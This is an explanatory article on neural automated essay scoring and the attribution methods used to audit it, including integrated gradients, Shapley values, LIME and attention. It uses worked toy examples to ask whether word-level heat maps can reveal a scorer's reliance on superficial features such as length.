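# Which words drive a neural essay score, and whether word-level attributions reveal reliance on superficial features

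## How neural models score essays, and why agreement with raters is not enough

Automated essay scoring is the use of computer programs to grade student writing. Its users include American states and language-testing agencies, according to *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (Singla, Parekh and colleagues, 2021), and the scores inform decisions about university places, jobs and visas. Some programs grade alongside a human rater, while others, such as those used in Ohio's public schools, can be the only grader. Many newer programs are neural scorers, which are neural networks that take in an essay and output a score, usually after training on essays that people have graded.

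A neural scorer produces a score without an explanation. Attribution methods try to explain the score by assigning each word or sentence a number, its attribution, for how much it contributed. Software can then colour the text by these numbers to make a heat map. Teachers and auditors often look at such maps to check a long-standing suspicion that the scorer rewards features that merely accompany good writing, such as length or difficult words. How much they can learn from a map depends first on how the scorer arrives at its scores.

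### From essay to number

The earliest systems used features that people chose by hand. Project Essay Grade, which dates from the 1960s, combined measurable proxies for writing quality by linear regression. E-rater, from the Educational Testing Service, fitted weights to features of grammar, vocabulary and style, and was one of the first systems to mark high-stakes tests. In *Automatic Text Scoring Using Neural Networks*, Alikaniotis, Yannakoudakis and Rei (2016) object that this approach is laborious because experts typically have to select and tune new features for each kind of task. But it had the advantage that anyone with access to the formula could see what it rewarded, including whether it gave a large weight to word count.

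A neural scorer dispenses with the list of features. Suppose a collection holds N essays, and raters gave essay i the score $y_i$. The program breaks each essay into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and looks up a vector for each one, a row of numbers that stands for the token. Layers of arithmetic combine the vectors, and the last layer reduces everything to a single number, the predicted score $\hat{y}_i$. Early in training the predictions are close to useless. The training program measures how bad they are by the mean squared error,

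$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2$$

Training then computes which way to change each adjustable number in the network to reduce L, changes them all slightly, and repeats. Because the errors are squared, missing a score by two points adds four times as much to L as missing it by one.

Alikaniotis and colleagues used a long short-term memory network, a kind of recurrent network. It processes the words in order and updates a fixed-size internal state at each one. The final state summarises the whole essay, and a linear unit turns that summary into a score. The researchers also trained the word vectors partly to predict essay scores. Ordinary word vectors place "computer" and "copmuter" close together because the two appear among the same neighbouring words. Without any spelling rule, the score-based training moved them apart because the misspelling appears more often in low-scoring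 essays. Training of this kind picks up whatever regularity in the essays lowers the error, whether or not it is part of the rubric (the written criteria that raters apply).

Much of the field has since moved to transformers. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, describes fine-tuned BERT as a standard baseline for neural scoring. BERT is a transformer first trained to fill in hidden words in a large body of text. Its attention mechanism lets the vector for each token draw on the vectors for all the others. To turn BERT into an essay scorer, researchers replace the part that predicts words with a new output layer and continue training on graded essays. Singla and colleagues built their scorer this way, with a single output and a squared-error loss.

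Some scorers are trained as classifiers, with one output per possible grade, as were most of the models in Ormerod and Kehat's *Long Context Automated Essay Scoring with Language Models* (2025). An auditor needs to know whether a scorer is a classifier, because an attribution for a classifier may explain the probability of a grade rather than the grade itself.

A third approach skips the training on graded essays. Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, gave large language models an essay and an instruction that began "You are an expert essay grader". One version of the instruction included little more than the scale, while the other included the full rubric. Including the rubric in the input does not guarantee that the model applies it.

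### The ASAP essays

Most research on neural scorers uses one dataset, from the Automated Student Assessment Prize (ASAP), a competition that the Hewlett Foundation sponsored on Kaggle in 2012. The dataset contains just under 13,000 scored essays, written by American students in grades 7 to 10 in response to eight prompts. The organisers released the test essays without scores, so later researchers made their own splits of the scored essays. The figures below come from Singla and colleagues.

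| Essay prompt | Type | Essays | Score range | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Argumentative | 1,783 | 2–12 | 350 | 23 |
| 2 | Argumentative | 1,800 | 1–6 | 350 | 20 |
| 3 | Reading comprehension | 1,726 | 0–3 | 150 | 6 |
| 4 | Reading comprehension | 1,772 | 0–3 | 150 | 4 |
| 5 | Reading comprehension | 1,805 | 0–4 | 150 | 7 |
| 6 | Reading comprehension | 1,800 | 0–4 | 150 | 8 |
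| 7 | Narrative | 1,569 | 0–30 | 250 | 12 |
| 8 | Narrative | 723 | 0–60 | 650 | 35 |

The answers to prompts 3 to 6 are short for essays, at about a paragraph each. They respond to a passage the student has read and have four or five possible marks. Prompt 8 asks for a story and has the fewest examples to learn from. Results averaged over all eight prompts therefore combine rather different tasks.

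Two raters marked each essay, and the official score combines their marks by rules that vary by prompt. According to Uto, prompts 1 and 7 use the sum, prompts 2 to 6 use either the higher or the lower of the two marks, and prompt 8 has its own summation rule. Studies that compute the target score differently, as Uto does for most prompts, are not strictly comparable with studies that use the official score.

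The successor, ASAP 2.0, is more uniform. *A large-scale corpus for assessing source-based writing quality* (Crossley, Baffour and colleagues, 2025) presents about 25,000 argumentative essays that American secondary students wrote in response to source texts. ASAP 2.0 also includes the source texts, consistent rubrics and demographic data on the writers, all of which the first collection lacked. Each essay has one overall score from 1 to 6, and the average length is about 360 words.

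### Quadratic weighted kappa

Researchers usually judge a scorer by how closely its marks match human marks. The standard statistic is quadratic weighted kappa (QWK), which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce and penalises each disagreement by its square:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad W_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(n-1)^2}$$

Here n is the number of possible scores, $O_{ij}$ is the number of essays to which the rater gave i and the scorer gave j, and $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two assigned scores independently, each with its usual distribution. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

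Suppose a rater gives four essays 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 3. Scorer A gives them 0, 1, 2 and 2. It misses one essay by one point, so its squared error is 1. The chance level comes from pairing every rater mark with every scorer mark. The squared differences over these sixteen pairs add up to 32, an average of 8 per four pairs. (The divisor in W appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels.) QWK is then 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Scorer B gives 0, 1, 2 and 0. It also gets three essays exactly right, but it misses the best one by three points. Its squared error is 9 and its chance level is 10, so QWK drops to 0.10. A scorer that gave every essay a 2 would get exactly 0.

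On real essays, models trained for scoring agree with human scores about as closely as two human raters agree with each other, or more closely. Over the eight ASAP prompts, Uto reports an average QWK of 0.754 between the two human raters, 0.752 for a plain BERT scorer and 0.817 for a stronger model that learns by comparing pairs of essays. On ASAP 2.0, Ormerod and Kehat report 0.745 for the human raters and between 0.784 and 0.798 for six fine-tuned models. Language models given only an instruction did worse in tests by Kucia and colleagues, where the best reached 0.60 on ASAP 2.0 with the full rubric and 0.53 without it. Kucia and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS models, which newer models have since overtaken, so these results are weak evidence about the best graders available now.

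Uto shows why it would be hasty to conclude that fine-tuned scorers now grade better than people. If each rater's mark is the essay's true score plus random error, averaging two raters' marks halves the variance of the error. A scorer compared with that average therefore has a less noisy target than one rater compared with the other. Uto calculates that on ASAP a scorer as error-prone as one human rater would reach about 0.805, and a scorer that predicted the true scores perfectly would reach about 0.926, the maximum that the noise in the marks allows. By this standard, plain BERT does worse than a single human rater, although its agreement with the average is almost the same as the raters' agreement with each other.

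QWK also has statistical weaknesses. Albatarni and Elsayed (2026), in *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, found that it can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance between common and rare scores, and the length of the scale. They recommend variants of another agreement coefficient, Gwet's AC2. A better coefficient would help, but it would still measure only agreement and wouldn't show how the scorer arrived at its scores.

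### Right marks for the wrong reasons

A test's construct is the ability it is meant to measure. For an essay test, the construct is the set of writing qualities named in the rubric. A measure is reliable if it gives consistent results across occasions and people, and valid if it measures what its makers intend. A construct-irrelevant feature is a property of the text that affects the score but is not part of the construct.

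QWK cannot detect such a feature, because it is calculated only from the two sets of marks, not from the text of the essays. If the four essays above were 60, 110, 150 and 210 words long, a program that awards one point for every full 50 words after the first 50 would give them 0, 1, 2 and 3. Its QWK would be 1, the maximum, but it would give the same marks to gibberish of the same lengths.

Alikaniotis and colleagues reported a QWK of 0.96 on ASAP, far above any other figure quoted here. *Automated Essay Scoring Using Transformer Models* (2021) cites Mayfield and Black's objection that this figure comes from pooling all eight prompts, which have very different scales, into one set. On such a pool, a program could achieve high agreement with raters just by identifying the prompt and giving every essay that prompt's average score. The network may have done more than this, but the 0.96 alone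 can't establish that.

Another case is the input limit of BERT and many of its relatives, which accept at most 512 tokens. The usual remedy for a longer essay is to cut off the end. Ormerod and Kehat consider this a serious flaw, since a model can hardly assess an essay's organisation without its last paragraphs. Yet their one model with the 512-token limit scored 0.790, against 0.798 for the best of their models that accept much longer texts. The gap must be small partly because the average essay fits within the limit. Even so, the comparison shows that QWK may fall very little when a scorer cannot see something the rubric asks about.

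Human marks can have the same problem. Uto's calculation assumes that the two raters err independently. If both are biased in the same direction, such as towards longer essays, averaging their marks leaves the bias in the target score. A model trained on that score learns the bias, which QWK then counts as accuracy.

In *Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models*, Hemenway and Wolfe (2026) argue, in line with professional testing standards, that agreement with raters is not enough to justify an automated scorer. The practical worry is that the scorer may misjudge students who write differently from those in the training set, whether by accident or on purpose. Singla and colleagues cite press reports from Utah that students lost marks for using keywords relevant to the question and gained marks for adding unrelated content.

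### Two kinds of superficial feature

A superficial feature is a property that predicts the score but is not what the rubric asks raters to judge. Some superficial features can be located in particular words or phrases of the essay. Examples are misspellings, rare vocabulary, linking phrases such as "in conclusion", and words copied from the essay prompt, such as "censorship" and "library" in ASAP prompt 2, which asks whether libraries should remove offensive books.

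An essay's length and its number of sentences are properties of the whole text and cannot be located in any single word. Such properties are not necessarily superficial, since organisation is also a property of the whole text and many rubrics explicitly list it as a criterion.

Whether a feature is superficial depends on the rubric. The tests that Hemenway and Wolfe studied give separate marks for Expression and for Conventions. A subject–verb agreement error is fair evidence for the Conventions mark but a poor basis for the Expression mark. Length is harder to classify, because developing an argument takes words, and a longer essay may score higher because it has more content. But extra words might raise the score even if they added nothing, and this is worth testing.

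The two kinds of feature are also correlated. Longer essays tend to contain more linking phrases, rare words and spelling mistakes, so a scorer that responds to one of these features will often appear to respond to the others.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

One way to judge an explanation of a score is by its faithfulness, meaning how closely it reflects what the model's output depends on. Suppose a heat map of an essay about libraries shows the word "censorship" adding 0.4 points to the score. The map is faithful for that word if replacing it with a neutral one lowers the score by about 0.4 points, and probably unfaithful if the score doesn't change.

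Plausibility is how convincing an explanation looks to a person. Most teachers will find an attribution map convincing if it highlights the writer's main claim, such as "Libraries should keep these books because readers can choose for themselves", even if the scorer would give the essay the same mark without that sentence. A map that highlights commas and the word "the" looks like a malfunction, but it may be an accurate picture of a bad scorer.

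An auditor looking for superficial features has to be especially careful, because an attribution map that fits the auditor's suspicion will seem more convincing than one that doesn't. Someone who already believes that a scorer rewards fancy words will be persuaded by a map that shows "plethora" in dark green.

Even when a scorer agrees with raters, an explanation of its scores may be unfaithful. Hemenway and Wolfe report agreement separately from what they call explanatory fidelity, which is how closely a simpler explanatory model reproduces the scorer's output.

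The question is whether colouring the words of an essay by their attributions can show which kind of feature a scorer uses. A misspelling occurs in a particular word, which can be coloured. If the scorer responds to length, a word-level attribution method still has to divide the credit among particular words, and the result may look like a preference for those words.

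## Choosing a method: how a score is divided among words and sentences

An attribution method takes a scorer and an essay and returns a number for each part of the essay. Different methods often return very different numbers. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. It attributes much of the disagreement to settings that users rarely see, such as what counts as the absence of a word. Besides the method, an auditor has to choose which output to explain, which units of text to assign numbers to, and which baseline to compare them with.

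A very small scorer makes the differences easy to see. Suppose it gives an essay one point if the essay contains at least one of two linking words, "however" and "therefore", and no points otherwise. Let a be 1 if "however" is present and 0 if it is absent, and define b in the same way for "therefore". The score is

$$F(a,b) = \min(1,\ a+b)$$

The essay contains both words, so a = b = 1 and F = 1. The methods below differ in how much of that point they assign to each word. Since a real network works on continuous numbers, F also has a value when a or b lies between 0 and 1.

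### Which output to explain

For a scorer with a single numerical output, the natural choice is to attribute the output before rounding, because most small changes to an essay have no effect on the rounded score. Singla and colleagues explained the regression score, so each word's attribution is a share of that score. If the developers rescaled the marks to run from 0 to 1 for training, the auditor has to convert the attributions back to the original scale. On ASAP prompt 1, whose marks run from 2 to 12, an attribution of 0.04 on the training scale equals 0.4 points.

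A classifier's last layer computes a raw number for each grade (a logit), and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. It is tempting to explain the probability of the grade that the essay received, but this can mislead. Suppose that adding a word changes the probabilities of grades 3, 4 and 5 from 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 to 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. The essay gets a 4 either way. Because the word lowered the probability of a 4, a map of that probability shows it as harmful, even though the expected grade rose from 3.8 to 4.3. Sarpong and Commey define attributions for classifiers on the logit of one class, which also concerns a single grade. For an audit, the expected grade is usually the better target:

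$$F(x) = \sum_k k\,p_k(x)$$

Here $p_k(x)$ is the probability that the classifier assigns to grade k for essay x.

A language model used as a grader writes its answer one token at a time, assigning a probability to every token in its vocabulary at each step. Producing a score is therefore a form of classification, as Walker and Ewetz (2025) point out in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) explains the log-probability of the token of interest, $\log P(x_T \mid x_{<T})$, where $x_T$ is that token and $x_{<T}$ is all the text before it. If the model answers "4", the attributions explain what made "4" likely, so the same problem arises as with a classifier. An auditor who can read the probabilities of all the permitted scores can compute an expected score here too.

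### Tokens, words and sentences

A token is often only part of a word. In one essay that Singla and colleagues display, the BERT tokeniser split the misspelling "affensive" into "af", "fen" and "sive". Each piece's vector has 768 entries in the standard version of BERT, and gradient-based methods compute an attribution for every entry. Adding up the entries gives the attribution of a token, and adding up the tokens gives the attribution of a word:

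$$\phi_{\text{word}} = \sum_{t \in \text{word}}\ \sum_{d} \phi_{t,d}$$

When the scores of a word's pieces are added together, they should keep their plus and minus signs. Some software takes absolute values first, so positive and negative contributions no longer cancel, and a word can look important merely because it has many pieces. Rare and misspelled words tend to break into more pieces than common ones, so summing absolute values can make a scorer look more sensitive to spelling or difficult vocabulary than it is.

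BERT also adds marker tokens at the start and end of the text. These correspond to no word but can receive credit, and in Singla and colleagues' BERT maps they received most of it. A display that omits them hides that part of the total. A 500-word essay can also exceed BERT's limit of 512 tokens. A heat map should mark the words beyond the limit as excluded from the input, because a neutral colour would suggest that the model processed them and that they had little effect on the score.

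### The baseline

A contribution to an essay's score can only be measured against a baseline in which the words are missing or neutral. The auditor can replace every token's vector with zeros or the average vector, replace every token with BERT's mask token, or use other real essays as the baseline.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, recommend an all-zero baseline for text. They concede that this input corresponds to no valid text, but argue that training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, so a vector of length zero is the limiting case of an unimportant word. They also advise developers to check that the baseline's score is close to zero.

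Singla and colleagues followed this recommendation, reasoning that an empty essay should score 0. That is a claim about the rubric, and the network may score an empty essay differently because it can output almost anything for an input unlike its training essays. The lowest mark on ASAP prompt 1 is also 2, not 0. If an essay scores 4.0 and the baseline scores 2.5, there are only 1.5 points to divide among the words. The auditor should score the baseline and report the result alongside the map.

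The choice of baseline can greatly change the attributions. In the linking-word example, the baseline (0, 0) is an essay with neither word, which leaves one point to divide. The baseline (1, 0) is an essay that already contains "however", so its score is already 1 and there is nothing to divide. Each result is correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey report that, for the same model and input, an all-zero baseline and an average baseline can give opposite signs to most features. An all-zero baseline also has as many positions as the essay, which matters for any question about length.

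For a language model, the baseline should replace only the essay and leave the instruction and rubric unchanged. Otherwise, part of the credit for the score goes to the rubric. Singla and colleagues similarly kept the stored answers unchanged in the baseline for a scorer that compares each essay with stored graded answers.

### Gradients

The gradient of the score with respect to an input number is a slope, the change in score per unit of change in that number when the change is tiny. Training software already computes such slopes for the network's adjustable numbers, and it can compute them for the input as well. If token t has a vector with entries $e_{t,d}$, its gradient-times-input attribution is

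$$\phi_t = \sum_d e_{t,d}\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial e_{t,d}}$$

The plain gradient omits the factor $e_{t,d}$ and measures only sensitivity. Multiplying the gradient by the input estimates the token's contribution compared with a zero vector, and the estimate is exact if F is linear. The method needs one forward pass to compute the score and one backward pass to compute all the gradients. Alikaniotis and colleagues also used gradients for their word maps in 2016, but they took the gradients of the error against an assumed score.

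At the essay (1, 1), the sum a + b is 2, well past the point where F levels off. A slight change to a or b leaves the score at 1, so both slopes are 0, and multiplying them by the input still gives 0. Sundararajan and colleagues argue against plain gradients with a one-variable version of this function, $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 its gradient is 0, although the output is one unit higher than at x = 0. They propose a minimum requirement, sensitivity, which gradients don't meet. It requires that a feature get a non-zero attribution if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the outputs differ.

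Real scorers usually level off more gradually. Sarpong and Commey give the example $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$, which rises by 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1 but has a slope of only 0.034 at x = 1. Similarly, if an essay scorer gave diminishing returns for linking words, their colour on a gradient map would be fainter the more of them an essay contained.

### Leave-one-out deletion

Leave-one-out deletion, which Sarpong and Commey classify as occlusion, measures a finite change instead of a slope. The auditor scores the essay, deletes or masks one word, scores the essay again, restores the word and moves on to the next:

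$$\phi_i = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus i})$$

Here $x_{\setminus i}$ is the essay without word i. The method needs only the scores, so it also works on a commercial scorer whose internals are secret.

In the linking-word example, deleting "however" leaves "therefore", which is enough to keep the point, so the difference in score is F(1, 1) − F(0, 1) = 0. Deleting only "therefore" also gives a difference of 0, but deleting both words lowers the score by the full point.

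An auditor would wrongly conclude from these zeros that the scorer ignores linking words, when they decide the entire score. A student with a score of 0 could gain the point by inserting "however" anywhere. The zeros show only that, in this essay, neither word is necessary as long as the other remains. Such substitutes are common in real essays. A student writing about libraries will use "books" many times, and deleting one occurrence may not change the score.

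Leave-one-out deletion undercounts words that can replace each other, but it overcounts words that raise the score only when they appear together. If the scorer requires both words, so that F = ab, deleting either one lowers the score from 1 to 0. Each word then gets 1, for a total of 2 on an essay that scored only 1.

### Integrated gradients

The gradient at (1, 1) is 0 because the score rose earlier, on the way from the baseline to the essay. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced, adds up the gradients along that way. Let x′ be the baseline, and let α run from 0 to 1. The point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline to the essay, and the attribution of input number i is

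$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the line runs from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so a and b both equal α and the score along the line is min(1, 2α). Raising a raises the score at a rate of 1 until α reaches 0.5, and at a rate of 0 after that. The average rate over the line is 0.5, so "however" gets 0.5, and by symmetry so does "therefore".

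The two attributions add up to the full point, and this is no accident. Let g(α) be the score at position α. By the chain rule its slope is

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), the difference between the essay's score and the baseline's score. Integrating the right side gives the sum of the attributions. Therefore

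$$\sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, lets an auditor read the attributions as shares of the difference in score. It is a weak guarantee, because a rule that gave the entire difference to the first word of every essay would also satisfy it.

In practice the software replaces the integral with an average over m steps:

$$\phi_i \approx (x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}$$

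With m = 5, the example has α = 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The slopes with respect to a are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so each word gets 0.4 and the total is 0.8, which is 20 per cent too low. With m = 25, each word gets 0.48 and the total is 0.96. Completeness is therefore a check on the arithmetic. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent of the correct value, although a translation network took 100 to 1,000. They advise using more steps when the total is inaccurate. Singla and colleagues applied the same 5 per cent margin to their essay scorers.

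An attribution of 0.5 for "however" is its share of the two words' combined effect on the score. Deleting "however" alone leaves the score unchanged rather than lowering it by half a point, so a test that removes one word at a time would wrongly count the attribution as an error.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among the players who produced it. Here the players are words. Start from the baseline, add the essay's words one at a time in a random order, and record how much the score changes when each word arrives. A word's Shapley value is its average change over all possible orders. If N is the set of the essay's n words, S is a set of words already present and v(S) is the score with only those words present, the formula is

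$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the words in S come before word i in a random order.

Two linking words can be added in two orders. If "however" comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 1, and "therefore" then adds nothing. In the other order, "therefore" raises the score and "however" adds nothing. Averaged over both orders, each word gets 0.5. Leave-one-out deletion gives each word 0 because it considers only orders in which that word comes last, when the other word has already raised the score.

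Integrated gradients and Shapley values can divide the same score differently. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). An essay scorer might work this way by taking the lower of an evidence rating and an organisation rating. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is the smaller one all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give 0.5 to each, because the output stays at 0 until both inputs have changed from 0 to their actual values. Sundararajan and colleagues call preferring one answer over the other "somewhat subjective".

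Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue for Shapley values from three conditions. The attributions must add up to the output, a missing feature must get 0, and a feature's attribution must not fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every context. They prove that, among methods that explain a score as a sum of contributions from present or absent features, only Shapley values meet all three. The proof takes the value function v as given, so it does not settle what should replace a missing word. Their definition averages the model's output over the words that might have filled the gaps, given the words that remain, but software often inserts a fixed baseline instead. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that the resulting texts, with many words missing, are so unlike the training data that they could distort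 the attributions.

An exact calculation for 500 words needs 2⁵⁰⁰ scores, about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰, so all practical versions are approximations. One option is to sample random orders. Another is Kernel SHAP, the approximation by Lundberg and Lee, which samples masks. A mask z is a list of ones and zeros that marks which words to keep. The software scores the masked essays and fits a weighted linear regression that predicts the score from the mask, with the weight

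$$\pi(z) = \frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|z|}\,|z|\,(n-|z|)}$$

where |z| is the number of words kept. The regression also has to match the baseline's score and the essay's score exactly. If it uses every possible mask, its coefficients equal the Shapley values. In the example, the masks that keep one word each have a weight of 1/2 and a score of 1. Given that the coefficients must add up to 1, the best fit is 0.5 for each word. For a 500-word essay, the combined weight of all masks that keep a single word is 1, against about 0.008 for all masks that keep 250. The regression therefore depends mostly on essays that are nearly empty or nearly complete.

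Gradient SHAP takes less computation because it averages the integrated-gradients calculation over several baselines, usually other examples from the data. Deep SHAP passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer, using rules that treat parts of the network as if they were linear.

### LIME

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) also scores randomly masked essays and fits a linear model to the results. It gives more weight to masked essays that resemble the original and usually adds a penalty to keep the number of words in the explanation small. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

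LIME's attributions depend heavily on the weights. If all four versions of the linking-word essay count equally, each word gets 0.5, but the fitted model predicts 1.25 for the version with both words, which scores 1. As the weight on the version with neither word shrinks, both coefficients fall towards 0, because the other three versions all score 1. LIME can therefore give any value between the leave-one-out answer and the Shapley answer, depending on a setting that most users leave at its default. Lundberg and Lee object that LIME's weights are chosen by rule of thumb and can violate the conditions that only Shapley values satisfy.

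### Attention weights

Many published heat maps show attention weights, which a transformer computes in any case. For each token i, an attention head scores how well every token j matches it and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_{j'}\exp(q_i\cdot k_{j'}/\sqrt{d})}$$

The network computes the vectors q and k from the tokens, and d is their dimension. The head then outputs a weighted average of a third set of vectors, $\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Since no weight can be negative, an attention map cannot show that a word lowered the score. The standard version of BERT has 144 heads, so the analyst must also choose which to display or how to combine them. Attention rollout, for example, multiplies the attention matrices of successive layers to estimate how much of each input token reaches the top layer.

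Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights explain predictions. They found that the weights did not correlate strongly with gradients or with leave-one-out deletion, although those two measures correlated well with each other. They also shuffled the attention weights in trained models, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but left the prediction almost unchanged. They found such weights, and argued that if two very different attention maps go with the same output, it is hard to present one of them as the reason for it.

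Suppose the network in the linking-word scorer gives "however" and "therefore" the same vector v. Weights of 0.5 and 0.5 produce the average v, and so do weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The score is the same in both cases, but the second set of weights makes "however" look nine times as important as "therefore".

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, object that Jain and Wallace treated the attention weights as independent of the parameters that compute them, so a trained network might never produce the alternative weights. They also hold that attention can be one plausible explanation without being the only one.

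The reply weakens the experiment with alternative weights. The low correlations also need caution, because gradients and leave-one-out deletion can both be 0 for words that jointly decide a score, so the two methods can agree and both be wrong. The correlation also depends on the architecture. *An Analysis of Attention over Clinical Notes for Predictive Tasks* (2019) found only a modest correlation between attention and gradients in a recurrent network but a higher one in a simpler model. Sundararajan and colleagues had already noted that a word can influence a recurrent network through its memory as well as through attention. What matters most for an audit is that an attention weight records how a head mixed its inputs, while the size and direction of the effect on the score depend on everything the network does afterwards. An attention map can therefore suggest words to test, but it is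 poor evidence that a scorer relies on them.

### Removing whole sentences

A teacher can do more with a coloured sentence than with a coloured comma. To score a sentence directly, the auditor removes all its words at once:

$$\phi_s = F(x) - F(x_{\setminus s})$$

Here $x_{\setminus s}$ is the essay without sentence $s$. A negative value means that the essay scored higher without the sentence. A writing-feedback program can rescore the essay with each sentence left out in turn and direct the student to the sentences whose removal changes the score most. If each rubric trait has its own scorer, the program can repeat this for each trait.

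Adding up the attributions of the words in a sentence can give a different answer from removing the whole sentence. If "however" and "therefore" are in the same sentence, removing that sentence lowers the score by one point. Integrated gradients also gives the sentence 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, but the leave-one-out values of its words add up to 0. If the two words are in different sentences, integrated gradients gives 0.5 to each sentence, although removing either sentence alone doesn't change the score.

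Real networks add further reasons for a mismatch. Removing a sentence shortens the essay and moves all later sentences forward. In a transformer, it also changes the vectors of the remaining words, because each depends on its context. Replacing the sentence with mask tokens keeps the length the same but produces a text no student would write. Removing a long sentence also takes away more text, so a large drop may be an effect of length. A good sentence that restates a point made elsewhere may get 0, so a 0 does not justify telling the student that the sentence was worthless.

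### What each method costs

The table shows how much computation each method needs for an essay of 500 words and 25 sentences. A forward pass computes one score, and a backward pass computes one set of gradients. The auditor chooses the number of steps, orders or masks, so the figures for methods that use them are examples.

| Method | Passes through the scorer | "However", "therefore" | Adds up to F(x) − F(x′) |
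|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0 | Only if F is linear |
| Leave one word out | 501 forward | 0, 0 | No |
| Leave one sentence out | 26 forward | Depends on the sentences | No |
| Integrated gradients, 50 steps | 50 forward, 50 backward | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes, apart from numerical error |
| Exact Shapley values | About 3 × 10¹⁵⁰ forward | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |
| Shapley values, 100 random orders | About 50,000 forward | About 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |
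| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 masks | About 2,000 forward | 0.5, 0.5 | Yes |
| LIME, 2,000 masks | About 2,000 forward | Between 0 and 0.5 each | Not in general |
| Attention weights | 1 forward | Not determined by F | No |

If a forward pass takes 20 milliseconds, leaving out each word in turn takes about ten seconds, and using 100 random orders of the words takes about 17 minutes. Seventeen minutes is acceptable for one disputed essay but not for each of the 13,000 in ASAP. Treating sentences instead of words as the players reduces 100 random orders to about 2,400 passes, which take about 48 seconds.

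For a fine-tuned scorer whose weights are available, integrated gradients is a sensible first choice, since it takes fairly little compute and does not miss words merely because the score has levelled off. Leave-one-out deletion is also worth running. If a word has a large integrated-gradients value but a leave-one-out value near 0, it probably has substitutes elsewhere in the essay. Removing the word and its suspected substitutes together tests this.

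### Methods for current language models

The older methods are still in use. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, lists deletion, gradients, LIME, Shapley values and attention as the main ways to score input tokens, and notes recent adaptations to decoder-only models, which process each token using only the tokens before it. Most language models that write text work this way. New proposals mostly use the older methods as baselines.

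*DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) splits every internal vector of a transformer into one part per input token and carries the parts forward through the layers. At the end, the parts add up exactly to the logit of the chosen output token. In a test on Llama 2, a language model with 13 billion parameters, masking the tokens that DePass ranked highest reduced the probability of the correct answer more than masking the top tokens from integrated gradients, Gradient SHAP or attention. When the researchers kept only the top tokens, the methods performed about equally well. DePass achieves its exact sum by holding the attention weights and the activations of the network's units fixed, so it leaves out a word's effect on how much weight the network gives to other words.

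Pramanik and colleagues start from the problem of vanishing gradients. Their method, HETA, combines the flow of attention towards the output token, the curvature of the log-probability (its second derivatives) and the change in the output probabilities from masking a token. It outperformed integrated gradients and eight other methods at picking out the relevant part of a text, but two language models labelled the relevant parts, so this test measures plausibility more than faithfulness. HETA would not help with the linking-word example. Where the score is completely flat, the curvature is also 0, and masking either word alone changes nothing, so both words would get 0. HETA's scores are also never negative.

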